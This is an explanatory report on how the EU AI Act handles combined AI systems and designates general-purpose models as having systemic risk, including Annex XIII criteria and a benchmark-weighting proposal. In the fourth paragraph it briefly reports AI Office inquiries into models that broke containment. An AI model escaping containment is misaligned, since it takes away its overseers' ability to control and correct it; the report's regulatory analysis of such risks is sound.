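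EU rules for high-risk systems may deal better with combinations of AI systems. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat several linked systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The aim is to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. This approach could cover a group of narrow services that together screen job applicants. But high-risk status depends on the intended purpose, so the rules would not cover a dangerous combination that nobody intended.

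### Designation under Annex XIII

The EU can also deal with a general-purpose model that its compute threshold misses. The Commission may designate the model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
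- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach, including the number of registered users

The third item is the closest the Act comes to counting combined tasks. It counts what a finished model can do, however the developer trained it, so it could include abilities nobody planned. The AI Act Service Desk says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which partly makes up for the rule that adding tools does not create a new model. But the Annex does not specify how many tasks are enough or how to separate one task from another, and it applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a narrow hacking model.

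The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, which it appointed in June 2026. The developer's new duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries about models at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke containment. But Bertuzzi (2026), citing an internal document, reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission gave low priority in 2026 to spelling out the designation criteria. Developers below the threshold therefore have little guidance on when to expect designation.

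Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer a more precise method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, also a study for the Joint Research Centre. They would combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into a weighted total and compare it with that of a reference model. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique for finding the combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few combinations capture most of the differences. In earlier research that the proposal cites, three combinations captured 97% of them.

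As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose four benchmarks have weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. A reference model that scores 70, 50, 60 and 90 has a total of 67. A new model that scores 72, 60, 80 and 88 has a total of 75.2, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities, although it did slightly worse on the last benchmark. To save money, evaluators could first rule out models that do badly on individual benchmarks.

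Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example of a reference model but leave the choice to the regulator. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters already scored higher than GPT-4o on a separate measure by Burden and colleagues. A model of that size would need about 119 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, by the usual formula. Benchmarks could therefore catch capable models that the compute threshold misses, but if the reference model is outdated, they would also include many models far less advanced than the leading ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months.

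Their measure is also better at identifying generally capable models than models that are exceptional in one dangerous field. The proposed benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, maths, programming and machine learning. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that coding benchmarks would not be effective for assessing biological capabilities. A model with average scores and an unusual knowledge of viruses could fall below both the compute and benchmark thresholds, and the Commission would have to find it through specialized tests or an alert from the panel.
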